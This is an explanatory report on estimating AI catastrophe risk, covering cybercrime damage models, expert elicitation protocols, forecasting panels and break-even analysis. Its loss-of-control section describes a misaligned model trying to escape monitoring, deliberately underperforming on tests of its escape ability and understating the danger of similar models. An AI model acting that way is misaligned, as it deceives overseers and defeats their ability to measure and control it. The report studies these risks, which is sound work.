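The AI available in late 2025 raised expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. Expected damage rose most, in relative terms, for the amateur fraudster, whom AI can help write convincing personal emails. It fell in the other two scenarios, government espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. In the simulated experts' assessment, AI tools might hinder skilled attackers, but part of the decrease came from how expected damage was calculated.

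For quantities, SaferAI's simulation uses a distribution with this average:

> mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the baseline number of gangs is most likely 10, with limits of 1 and 40. The mean is 13.5, because the range extends further above 10 than below it. If a simulated expert says that AI will raise the most likely number to 11, with limits of 8 and 14, the mean falls to 11. The estimated damage goes down because the expert gives a narrower range, even though the expert expects more crime. Murray and colleagues found that their simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way.

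The average of the human estimates was far above the typical value, and at least three-quarters of the simulated totals fell below that average. An expected-loss decision uses the average, so it would depend mostly on the few simulations with very high damage. Murray and colleagues present their main results as multiples of the baseline and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### How the assumptions change the total

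SaferAI's models treat most factors as independent, and the deployment example shows how much this assumption can matter. Suppose the developer is unsure about two of its four numbers, the expected number of attempts (0.1) and the chance that an attempt with outside access ends in catastrophe (1 in 100). It thinks each estimate is equally likely to be right, ten times too high, or ten times too low.

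| Treatment of the two uncertain numbers | Probability of catastrophe if kept | Best option at a $1 trillion loss | Best option at a $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best guesses only | 1 in 100,000 | Keep | Restrict |
| Uncertain and independent | 14 in 100,000 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Uncertain and always wrong together | 34 in 100,000 | Restrict | Withdraw |

The best guesses are the same in every row. Uncertainty raises the average because a value ten times higher than the best guess adds far more than a value ten times lower subtracts. If the two numbers tend to be wrong in the same direction, their worst values coincide and the average rises further. Their errors may well be linked this way, since a model that tries harder to escape than the developer expects could also be more dangerous once it has escaped.

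SaferAI's simulation captures some of this because each run takes all its factors from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. But factors can't influence each other in the simulation, so it can't show more criminals joining in when attacks become more profitable. Statistical tools can link factors, but experts then have to estimate another number for each link.

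SaferAI also holds defences fixed while attackers get better AI, and assumes that attackers can use everything the AI can do. Both assumptions raise the total. If defenders cut the attackers' chance of success by a fifth at each of three stages, the number of successful attacks would fall by almost half.

Omitting a scenario lowers the total because its losses are counted as zero. The nine scenarios are narrow so that experts can picture them, and Murray and colleagues say that covering much more of cybercrime would take many more scenarios. Analysts can add a "leak" term for unknown routes within a scenario, but SaferAI set it to zero for simplicity. In the deployment example, one missed route made catastrophe eleven times more likely.

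These errors may not cancel out, and even small ones compound when they are in the same direction. If experts set each of ten factors 20% too high, the product is about six times too high.

One response is to use coarser numbers. Murray and colleagues describe a version of probabilistic risk assessment for AI by Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, who multiply the chance that a dangerous capability exists, the chance that someone misuses it and the chance that the misuse does harm. Analysts place the likelihood in a broad band instead of giving an exact figure. A band better reflects what they know, but it can be too broad to settle a decision. Suppose $10 trillion is at stake and a restriction removes four-fifths of the risk. The developer should keep the model if the probability is 1 in a million and restrict it if the probability is 1 in 100,000, but could not choose between these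 options using a tenfold band that contained both probabilities.

### Splitting the question or asking for the total

One critic of SaferAI's approach suggests skipping most of the multiplication and instead telling cybersecurity experts everything known about a new model, then asking them how much damage it will do in a year. Their answers can account for many more criminals joining in when attacks pay well, or companies spending more on defence as losses mount. A chain of narrow estimates omits such effects unless its designers think of them, and any one of them could change the total more than all the careful work on individual stages.

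The critic also distrusts the agreement that narrow questions produce. Experts who agree about every stage but disagree about total damage must disagree about how the stages combine. Multiplying their answers in a structure someone else chose hides that disagreement.

Jakub Kryś, a co-author of the cyber study, replies that experts find narrow questions easier to think about. Two experts asked about total damage may picture different attacks, and their answers may differ for that reason alone. He points to research from the 1980s and 1990s in which splitting up a question improved estimates. He concedes that those findings may not apply here, and that combining the answers may cancel out any gain from the narrow questions. He agrees that fixed defences are a serious weakness, but doubts that experts would do better by working out the consequences in their heads.

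Murray and colleagues had already accepted part of the critic's argument. An expert may know roughly how often government hackers break into a certain kind of network without being able to list all their methods. Splitting that estimate by method could make it worse, because any list will miss some.

The critic seems right about the total, since the largest errors probably come from what the chain omits. But a developer choosing a restriction also needs to know where the danger arises, because tighter monitoring won't help with a route it doesn't cover. The developer could make both kinds of estimate and compare them. If the chain gives 1 in 100,000 and experts asked directly say 1 in 1,000, either the chain lacks something important or the experts are mistaken. With $1 trillion at stake, the first figure supports keeping the model and the second supports restricting it, so the gap would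 be worth investigating. Kryś says SaferAI would like to check its detailed estimates against direct ones but hasn't yet had the time or money.

### A dollar figure for releasing one model

Anterola and colleagues use the same basic formula to estimate the harm from public access to a single model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. They start from an estimate of $500 billion a year in cybercrime losses, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide the $500 billion among ten kinds of attack, then estimate how many attacks AI would add, how many of those would succeed and how much each success would cost.

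The estimate for ransomware attacks on large companies assumes 50,000 attempts a year without AI and 10% more with it. Of the 5,000 additional attempts, 60% succeed and cost $4 million each, adding $12 billion in harm. The total for all ten kinds of attack is $67.9 billion a year.

The 60% success rate comes from a test in which Mythos Preview completed the whole attack on a simulated company network in 6 of 10 runs. Anterola and colleagues also multiplied success estimates for the separate stages, most of them taken from SaferAI's ransomware scenario, and got 8.4%, about a seventh of the test result. They don't resolve the discrepancy. Neither figure measures how often criminals succeed against real companies, which differ from a test network.

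The lower rate would reduce the total only to about $52 billion, because most of the harm comes from low-skill crime such as mass phishing, and the test result doesn't affect that part of the calculation. The formula still gives $49.9 billion for a model that failed every run of the test, and $55.9 billion for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which completed 2 of 10 runs. A developer deciding whether to release Mythos Preview needs the marginal risk, which is closer to $12 billion than to $68 billion if a model like GPT-5.5 is already available to everyone.

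Anterola and colleagues also estimate how the harm depends on who can use the model.

| Access to the model | Added harm if cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download and modify it | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access through the developer | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
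| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Approved users only | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |

The reduction in harm of more than 99% from limiting the model to approved users is an assumption about how well identity checks and monitoring keep criminals out. Anterola and colleagues say that the access effects, the extra attack volumes and the division among ten kinds of attack are their own priors, meaning starting assumptions that still need evidence. They chose the ten baseline amounts to add up to $500 billion. They also skipped the Monte Carlo step, so the range in each row reflects only uncertainty about the baseline.

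The $67.9 billion estimate also excludes any benefit from AI helping defenders. As a check, Anterola and colleagues removed three-quarters of the added harm from low-skill crime, which left $30.7 billion. But defensive AI could also reduce existing crime. If it cut the $500 billion baseline by 14%, that would offset the whole $67.9 billion, and releasing the model would do no net harm. The claim they defend most firmly is that public access adds more than $1 billion a year in harm, before counting any benefit to defenders. This holds at both ends of the baseline range.

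### Why biological risk gets no figure

Anterola and colleagues tried the same method on biological weapons but stopped before producing a numerical estimate. Analysts can correct a bad cybercrime estimate using records of attacks, successes and losses, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare in modern times that none of the three factors has a usable record.

The absence of attacks puts an upper limit on how common they are, as Murray and colleagues note, but the limit is loose. Even if such attacks happened once a decade on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in 30 years.

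Experiments can show whether AI helps people with some of the work, but the results so far are hard to interpret. Anterola and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND study in which teams using AI produced attack plans not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. In later trials by Anthropic, people helped by Claude Opus 4.5 scored nearly twice as high on written protocols, but the company judged the next model slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so the difference may be due to chance.

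Even a clear trial result would not be enough to estimate the expected loss, because the trial does not measure how likely a successful attack is without AI. Suppose a trial proved that AI doubles the chance of a successful attack that would kill a million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million per death. If the annual probability without AI is 1 in a million, AI adds $10 million a year to the expected loss. If it is 1 in 1,000, AI adds $10 billion a year.

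Analysts also disagree about how the stages combine. When every stage must succeed, the overall chance of success can't exceed the chance of completing the hardest stage, so an AI that supplies only knowledge may add little while practical laboratory work remains difficult. But there may be more than one way past a difficult stage, and AI is starting to help with laboratory work too. Anterola and colleagues don't settle either point. They want a panel of experts to estimate each stage, and a test that covers the whole process, before anyone sets a numerical threshold.

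Luca Righetti, whose work Murray and colleagues mention, estimated how much the probability of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist would rise if AI produced certain hypothetical test results. Such figures can support a decision, but they rest on judgement throughout, and there is no record of past attacks to check them against.

### Loss of control

The method fits loss of control worst. Its third step is to estimate how much damage would occur without AI, which is zero for an AI system escaping its developer's control. A percentage increase over zero is meaningless, so experts can't adjust a known figure upwards as they do for ransomware and have to estimate the whole risk from scratch.

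Murray and colleagues expect their method to extend to loss of control, because such an event also has an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But the actor is the AI itself, which makes the number of attempts harder to estimate. Criminals want money, and investigators know roughly how many gangs exist and how often they attack. A misaligned model's attempts depend on aims that its developer did not intend and may not have discovered.

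The indicators are also less reliable here, because a model that is trying to escape control might deliberately perform badly on tests of its ability to do so, whereas a criminal gang has no influence over a model's test scores. Murray and colleagues point out that hidden ability of this kind would lower the estimate in every scenario at once, and that its probability could matter more than any other number in the calculation. In the deployment example, a model that hid its skill at evading monitoring would make both the original system and the restricted one look safer than they are.

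Kryś says that SaferAI is taking a very different, more qualitative approach to loss of control. The developer in the deployment example can still multiply its four numbers, but it would have to rely on expert judgement for most of them.

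## Asking experts in a structured way

A developer that asks its staff in a meeting how likely a catastrophe is may learn mainly what the most senior person thinks. People also tend to stay close to the first number they hear, and to judge an event likely if they can easily imagine it. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining expert judgements as probabilities or ranges. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024), a guide for health agencies, compares five such procedures, which differ mainly in how much the experts talk to one another and who combines their answers into a single estimate.

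### Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, a survey in rounds that researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts answer separately, and a facilitator sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons before each new round. The experts don't know who gave which answer, so none of them has to openly contradict a senior colleague.

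Answers usually converge over the rounds, but researchers have no standard test for when a panel has reached consensus. Soares and colleagues found thresholds ranging from 51% to 80% agreement. The European Food Safety Authority's version avoids the problem by stopping after a fixed number of rounds and averaging the final answers.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) adds open discussion to Delphi's private answers. Experts first answer alone, then see everyone's anonymous estimates and debate the evidence, without having to reach a consensus. Each expert then gives a second private answer, and the organisers average these. The protocol aims to limit anchoring, overconfidence and domination by a few voices, according to *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, which used it to judge whether published findings would replicate.

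To address overconfidence, organisers using IDEA ask each expert for the lowest and highest plausible values, a best estimate, and how confident they are that the truth lies between the two limits. Suppose an expert is asked how often a model will try to evade monitoring next quarter, and answers 4, 20 and 10, with 60% confidence. To compare this with other answers, the organisers stretch the range to 80% confidence by multiplying each limit's distance from the best estimate by 80/60, which gives a range of 2 to about 23. Earlier research found that people are less overconfident when they choose their own confidence level than when the organisers set one.

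In the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), experts give a joint answer. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes how the experts train on a practice problem and declare any personal interest in the result. Each then writes down a minimum and maximum, followed by a median and quartiles. Starting with the extremes should keep experts from settling on a central value and adding too narrow a range around it.

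The group then discusses the individual answers. If the experts still disagree, the facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion. Experts can keep their own views while accepting that such an observer would give some weight to a rival's. Soares and colleagues warn that a push for consensus can still make the final range too narrow, and that the method needs an experienced facilitator.

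### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke instead tested the experts. In his classical model, experts answer the questions of interest along with "seed" questions, whose answers the organisers already know. For each question, they give three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

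Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the scores. The first measures calibration:

> Calibration = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2*N* × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ))

*N* is the number of seed questions, pₖ is the share of true values that should fall in bin *k*, and sₖ is the share that did. The sum measures how far apart the two sets of shares are. The score, calculated using the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (χ²₃), is approximately the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance.

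The second score measures how much an expert's ranges narrow things down:

> Information = average over questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ)

Here rₖ is bin *k*'s share of a background range wide enough to hold every expert's values and the true answer, with a small margin. The expert's weight is then proportional to

> Calibration × Information, or zero if Calibration is below a cutoff α

The organisers choose the cutoff that gives the combined panel the highest score when they treat it as one more expert.

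Suppose two experts each answer 20 seed questions, so the ideal counts in the four bins are 1, 9, 9 and 1. A cautious expert gets 2, 8, 9 and 1, for a calibration score of 0.83. An overconfident expert gets 4, 6, 6 and 4, for a score of 0.006, because 8 of the 20 true values fall outside their ranges.

If the cautious expert's 90% ranges each cover half the background range, divided equally between the bins, their information score is 0.37. The overconfident expert's ranges each cover a tenth of the background range, which gives a score of 1.76. If both experts pass the cutoff, multiplying each expert's calibration score by their information score gives the cautious expert about 97% of the weight. The overconfident expert's higher information score doesn't make up for their poor calibration, and fame doesn't affect the weights.

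### What validation studies found

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people to predict conditions on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, such as water temperature and starfish numbers, and later compared their predictions with measurements. They randomly assigned participants to eight groups and held two rounds of predictions, with a discussion in between. Both rounds were completed by 58 people. After the discussion, six of the eight groups were more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals. The groups' 80% ranges contained the truth about 69% of the time in the first round and 77% in the second.

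Years of experience and self-rated expertise did not predict accuracy, and the most accurate participants were not among those whom colleagues had recommended. Combining the answers of all 58 people worked no better than combining those of a typical group of five to nine. First-round answers varied widely on two questions that turned out to be ambiguous, and the facilitator clarified them before the discussion. The study had no control group, so the second answers may have improved simply because people thought again.

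The evidence for Cooke's weights is harder to judge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis (2022)* describes a comparison across 45 studies in which his weighting beat equal weighting 44 times. Both methods were scored by multiplying calibration by information, the same formula that sets Cooke's weights, which may have favoured his method. Williams and colleagues review other researchers who found that equal weights did about as well, or that Cooke's weights gave narrower but less well-calibrated ranges.

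Williams and colleagues also directly compared SHELF, the two mathematical methods and individual experts while helping to plan a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. In that single exercise, SHELF did best, followed by the two mathematical methods, and all three beat the individual experts. Soares and colleagues conclude that there is little or no empirical evidence for choosing one approach over another. The studies do support asking several people instead of one.

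Seed questions can also mislead when their answers depend on a common cause. In Calleo's example, a single surprise shared by well-calibrated experts pushes the answers to many questions into the same bins. In his simulations, a test that should reject 5% of calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them. He estimated that the 18 to 21 seed questions in three real studies carried only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind helps less and less. In Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number would be worth at most about 15 independent questions.

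### Why test questions cannot check a catastrophe estimate

All these tests used quantities that someone could later measure. An expert who predicts water temperature well has shown some skill with uncertainty, but may still be wrong about how an AI system would escape control. Organisers cannot fix this by choosing test questions closer to the catastrophe, because there are no past cases to draw them from.

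The probabilities are also too small to test. Suppose one expert gives each of 20 unrelated events a probability of 1 in 1,000 and another gives each 1 in 100,000. Even if the first expert is right, there is a 98% chance that none of the events happens, and in that case both experts would look equally good. Cooke's standard questions do not go beyond the 5% and 95% points, so they cannot show whether an expert can tell 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

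Seed questions might still identify experts who are badly overconfident about ordinary quantities, such as the success rate of a monitoring system. That would help with some parts of the developer's calculation.

### When the combining rule decides

Suppose the developer in the deployment example asks five experts for the probability of catastrophe if it keeps the model for the quarter. They answer 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million, 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by five, is about 2%. The geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the fifth root, is about 1 in 40,000, roughly 800 times lower.

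The table shows the expected losses at a $10 trillion loss, assuming that the restriction removes four-fifths of the risk whichever expert is right.

| Combining rule | Probability if kept | Keep | Restrict | Withdraw | Lowest expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1 in 50 | $200 billion | $40 billion | $0.5 billion | Withdraw |
| Geometric mean | 1 in 40,000 | $250 million | $100 million | $500 million | Restrict |
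| Median | 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $70 million | $500 million | Restrict |

At a $1 trillion loss, the choice of rule matters even more, because the arithmetic mean favours withdrawing the model while the geometric mean favours keeping it without restrictions.

The arithmetic mean makes sense if the developer thinks one of the five experts is right but has no idea which. In that case, there is a 1 in 5 chance that the true probability is 1 in 10, which alone adds 2% to the mean. The geometric mean makes more sense if all five are making rough guesses at the same number and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

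The arithmetic mean has the stronger case for an expected-loss decision, because calculating the expected loss separately for each of the five experts and averaging the results gives the same answer as averaging their estimates first. But the developer must still decide how much weight each expert deserves, and equal weights are a strong assumption. The fifth expert may have noticed a danger that the others missed, or may have misunderstood the question.

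With $10 trillion at stake, giving the fifth expert a weight of only 1 in 500, and splitting the rest equally among the others, is enough to justify withdrawing the model. No set of seed questions could show whether that expert deserves a weight of 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000. If the developer leaves the fifth expert out, the decision changes from withdrawing the model to restricting it under the arithmetic mean, and from restricting it to keeping it under the geometric mean.

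Very low answers, by contrast, affect the geometric mean much more than the arithmetic mean. If the first expert had said 1 in 10 trillion instead of 1 in 10 million, the arithmetic mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to about 1 in 630,000, and the developer would keep the model. An answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero whatever the other four experts said. Williams and colleagues give this as one reason to use the arithmetic mean.

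Some forecasters do use the geometric mean for catastrophes. Samotsvety (2024), a forecasting group, listed individual probabilities of 10%, 2% and 0.8% for an accidental biological or chemical disaster and reported a combined figure of 2.6%. The arithmetic mean is 4.3%. The choice of rule matters much less here than for the five experts above, because these forecasters disagreed by a factor of about 12 and the experts disagree by a factor of a million.

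Extreme answers in either direction have little effect on the median. It would stay at 1 in 100,000 even if the fifth expert were certain of catastrophe, which helps if that expert is careless but hides a serious risk if they are right. The developer could keep all five answers as a range, but it would then no longer have a single expected loss to compare.

### What 272 specialists estimated

Saeri and colleagues ran the largest Delphi study of AI risks so far. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. The study covered 24 risks, but experts rated only those in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The severity scale implied a price of $100,000 per death.

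The experts' mean estimate of the probability of a catastrophe if companies and governments carry on as usual was 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. It was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With "pragmatic" and cost-effective safety measures, the estimate fell to 12% for each of the top two risks and from about 17% to 7% for competition between developers and governments, but it was still at least 5% for every risk.

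Saeri and colleagues warn that these percentages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The top figure, about a fifth, does not come from counting catastrophes across many similar five-year periods. Its published interval, 17% to 26%, shows how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of similar experts, but does not account for the possibility that all of them could be wrong in the same direction.

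The figures cannot be added or multiplied together to get an overall probability. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% probability, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask about that joint probability, and they expect the risks to be correlated. Some risks also overlap. For example, an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both of the top two headings.

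The estimated benefit of safety measures is uncertain too. Saeri and colleagues kept the description of those measures short to avoid anchoring the experts on a budget, so each expert may have imagined different policies. The estimates fell most for risks that started high, which may mean that those risks are easier to reduce or only that they had further to fall.

The panel's 21.5% is the total risk from all AI systems, and it counts losses from $100 billion upwards. A developer needs the marginal risk of keeping one model, for a much larger loss, and the Delphi study gives no way to get from one to the other. If the developer used 21.5% anyway and spread it evenly over 20 quarters, the risk would be about 1.2% a quarter, 1,200 times the 1 in 100,000 in the deployment example.

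### Forecasting tournaments and panels

Specialists in AI risk know the subject but are not necessarily good forecasters. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The participants worked in teams and tried to persuade one another over several months.

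The organisers could not reward anyone for correctly predicting human extinction, so for distant questions they rewarded participants for predicting what other skilled forecasters would say. After discussion, the median AI expert still put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

Some of the shorter-term questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025), both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the probability of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts had put it at 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters assigned an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and experts assigned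 24.6%.

This does not show that the experts are also right about extinction. The four results may have a common cause, faster AI progress than most people expected, so together they could provide little more evidence than a single result. Across all 38 questions with known answers, including many about climate technology and weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy substantially.

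Forecasters' accuracy on the resolved short-term questions had almost no correlation with how worried they were about extinction. The organisers had hoped that this accuracy would show whose long-term forecasts to trust.

The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel, LEAP, with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. It repeats earlier questions to see how views change. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the results from May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%.

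The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, their median estimate is 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100. If progress is rapid, it is 1% by 2030 and 10% by 2100.

### Why the estimates differ so much

Some of the difference between these studies comes from the events they asked about.

| Study | Event caused by AI | Deadline | Probability |
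|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Saeri and colleagues, highest single risk | More than 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a comparable harm | 2030 | 21.5% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, LEAP experts | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.08% (slow progress) or 1% (rapid) |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 superforecasters | Death of over 10% of humanity | 2030 | 0.01% |

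The probabilities in the lower rows are unsurprisingly much smaller than those in the Delphi study, since a tenth of humanity is about 800 million people. In that study, a $100 billion cyberattack would count as a catastrophe even if it killed no one.

Different definitions do not fully explain the gap between the two groups' estimates. The LEAP experts gave a 1 in 4 chance that their smaller disaster, if it ever happens, comes by 2031. Multiplying that by the 62% suggests a probability of roughly 15% by that date, although multiplying medians is only approximate. The Delphi experts gave a higher figure for one risk alone, by an earlier date and with a higher threshold for deaths. They could count intangible harms, and perhaps losses spread over many events, but they also seem to have been more worried.

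Selection is one possible reason. Saeri and colleagues invited 826 specialists through channels they could track, and 20% of them completed the survey. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer questions about it. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The movement has long treated AI as a serious danger, but people may join it because they already find the arguments convincing, so the difference in attendance alone does not show which group was biased.

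In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute selected two groups of 11 people who disagreed about AI risk, one sceptical and one concerned. The sceptics included nine superforecasters. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group gave a 20% probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%. A developer that recruited its panel from either group could get a precise-looking answer that depended almost entirely on whom it had invited.

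The form of the question can matter even more. When researchers asked members of the public about the risk of human extinction, the median answer was 5% when the question asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds and gave examples of rare events. Many people rarely use percentages below 1%, so a question that asks for a percentage may not reveal whether they mean 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. A developer interested in probabilities near 1 in 100,000 should try both versions before relying on either answer.

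Experts can also be anchored by numbers they are shown. The background material for the 2022 tournament listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were 5%, so participants who knew little about the subject had an obvious number to stay close to.

Using different averages can also widen the gap. Saeri and colleagues report means, while the institute mostly reports medians. If most experts give a low probability and a few give a very high one, the mean will be much higher than the median, as in the five-expert example.

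Experts may also start from different beliefs about what AI can already do. In a memo on biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the annual probability of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models reached certain capabilities. The experts were underestimating what existing models could do at the time. An expert's overall estimate can therefore be out of date when they give it. Asking for a separate probability at each level of capability makes this easier to correct.

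Even careful organisers can misreport what they asked. The institute first said that the average LEAP expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had actually asked the experts what share of panellists would later choose "rapid" as the best description. A forecaster could be sure that progress would be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. After critics pointed this out, the institute changed the wording of its report.

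### Language models as stand-ins for experts

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three or four months, and many developers release new models more often than that. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) replaced the human experts with language models. As SaferAI had done, they gave five copies of a model different professional roles. Another copy acted as facilitator and summarised the arguments without saying who had made them, and the five then revised their estimates.

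Lorenz and Fritz checked the estimates against known answers using three sets of computer security tasks. They hid one AI system's success rate and asked the panel to estimate it from the other systems' results. With the two most advanced models they tried, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates and an average error of about 5 percentage points. The estimates became much worse when the names of the systems and tasks were concealed, so the models were using those names.

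They also repeated three studies that had used human experts. In one, two human panels had estimated how much AI would help someone write malicious software, and their estimates differed by almost 17 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5 points of one panel's. Claude Opus 4.1's estimates were higher, about 13 points from the same panel's.

The second was SaferAI's study with nine human experts. The models again came close on probabilities but diverged on open-ended quantities such as the number of attackers. On one question about ransom payments, both sets of simulated experts gave figures far below the human ones. Their written reasoning showed that most had multiplied the average payment by the share of victims who pay, although the question concerned only victims who do pay. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's answers were within 6% of the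 human median. Asking a human panel again would have taken much longer, and the experts would have remembered their first answers.

The third study concerned melting ice sheets. For 2050 under high warming, both models predicted a sea-level rise of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' median. For 2300, the models' medians differed by a factor of 2.6. Their estimates differed most on questions far from any data, where the human experts were also least certain.

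Lorenz and Fritz also found that, in the repeat of SaferAI's study, estimates from copies of one model with different roles differed on average by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 points after the facilitator's summary. Different models playing the same role still differed by 4.4 points. Using several models therefore reveals more disagreement than assigning more roles. In the tests with known answers, the simulated experts' plausible ranges contained the true answer in only 39% to 80% of cases.

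Lorenz and Fritz acknowledge that nobody can check the estimates that matter most, because the quantities have no observable true value. Their best results are for success rates that are high enough to measure, with similar systems available for comparison. A quarterly catastrophe probability of 1 in 100,000 has neither advantage. Loss of control adds another difficulty, because a model with unintended aims might have a reason to understate the danger from models like itself.

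## Break-even losses and the value of more evidence

In a break-even analysis, an analyst calculates how large a loss would have to be to change the decision, then judges only whether the real loss is above or below that amount. This can help because people who disagree about the size of a catastrophe may still agree that it would exceed a certain amount.

### The two lines in the deployment example

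The break-even loss between two options is the size of loss at which they have the same expected loss. In the deployment example, restricting the model costs $50 million and lowers the probability of catastrophe from 10 in a million to 2 in a million. The restriction pays for itself if that cut of 8 in a million is worth at least $50 million:

> 0.000008 × L = $50 million, so L = $6.25 trillion

Withdrawing the model costs another $450 million and removes the remaining 2 in a million:

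> 0.000002 × L = $450 million, so L = $225 trillion

The developer should therefore keep the model if the loss would be below $6.25 trillion, withdraw it if the loss would be above $225 trillion, and restrict it in between.

Some disputes about prices do not affect the decision. Posner's $600 trillion value for human extinction and the $80 quadrillion from the VSL calculation are both above the upper line. For a catastrophe that kills a million people, the lines are $6.25 million and $225 million per death. The Department of Transportation's $14.2 million and the $20 million implied by California's law both fall between them, so anyone who wants the model left unrestricted has to defend a value below $6.25 million per death.

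The lines also help with losses that have no price. At $10 million per death, the upper line equals 22.5 million deaths. An official who can't say how many deaths would be as bad as a permanent dictatorship may still feel sure that the number is higher than 22.5 million.

But these break-even losses depend on the estimated probabilities. If the true probabilities are ten times higher, the break-even losses fall to $625 billion and $22.5 trillion. An analyst who doubts both the probability and the loss can instead set thresholds for probability times loss. If the restriction removes four-fifths of the risk, the developer should keep the model when that product is below $62.5 million and withdraw it when it is above $2.25 billion.

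The break-even losses also depend on how much of the risk the restriction removes. If it removed only half, it would be the best option for losses between $10 trillion and $90 trillion. If it removed less than a tenth, it would never be the best option, because it costs a tenth as much as withdrawal.

### US guidance on benefits without a price

US regulators use break-even analysis when they cannot put a price on what a rule achieves. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives the example of a water-quality rule that costs $105 million a year and reduces pollution in rivers and streams. Officials only have to judge whether the cleaner water is worth at least $105 million a year.

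Legal Planet's *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), a blog post on environmental regulation, accepts that the final decision in such cases rests with the president and the president's appointees. Break-even analysis gives them a definite question to answer, but they could just assert that the benefits are large enough, so they also need to give reasons.

The federal government's general guidance on these calculations is Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issues to agencies. In the 2003 version, OMB tells agencies to do a break-even analysis when benefits or costs they cannot quantify are likely to be important. The Biden administration issued a new version in November 2023. Within two weeks of taking office in 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revoke it and reinstate the 2003 text (*Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*, 2025, Federal Register).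 OMB did so on 12 February 2025, and the White House list of its memos shows no later change to the circular up to late June 2026.

The guidance may carry less weight than it used to. *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration kept the long-standing order on regulatory analysis and White House review, and extended it to independent agencies. But it also finds that cost-benefit analysis appears to be "taking a back seat" to legal arguments. In an October 2025 memo, OMB encouraged agencies to repeal rules on legal grounds instead of relying on such analysis.

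Trump's order also requires agencies to offset the cost of new rules by removing costs from at least ten old ones, with exceptions for areas such as national security. An AI safety rule's expected benefits could therefore far exceed its costs, and the agency could still need savings from unrelated rules before issuing it. None of this binds private developers, since the circular covers only federal rulemaking.

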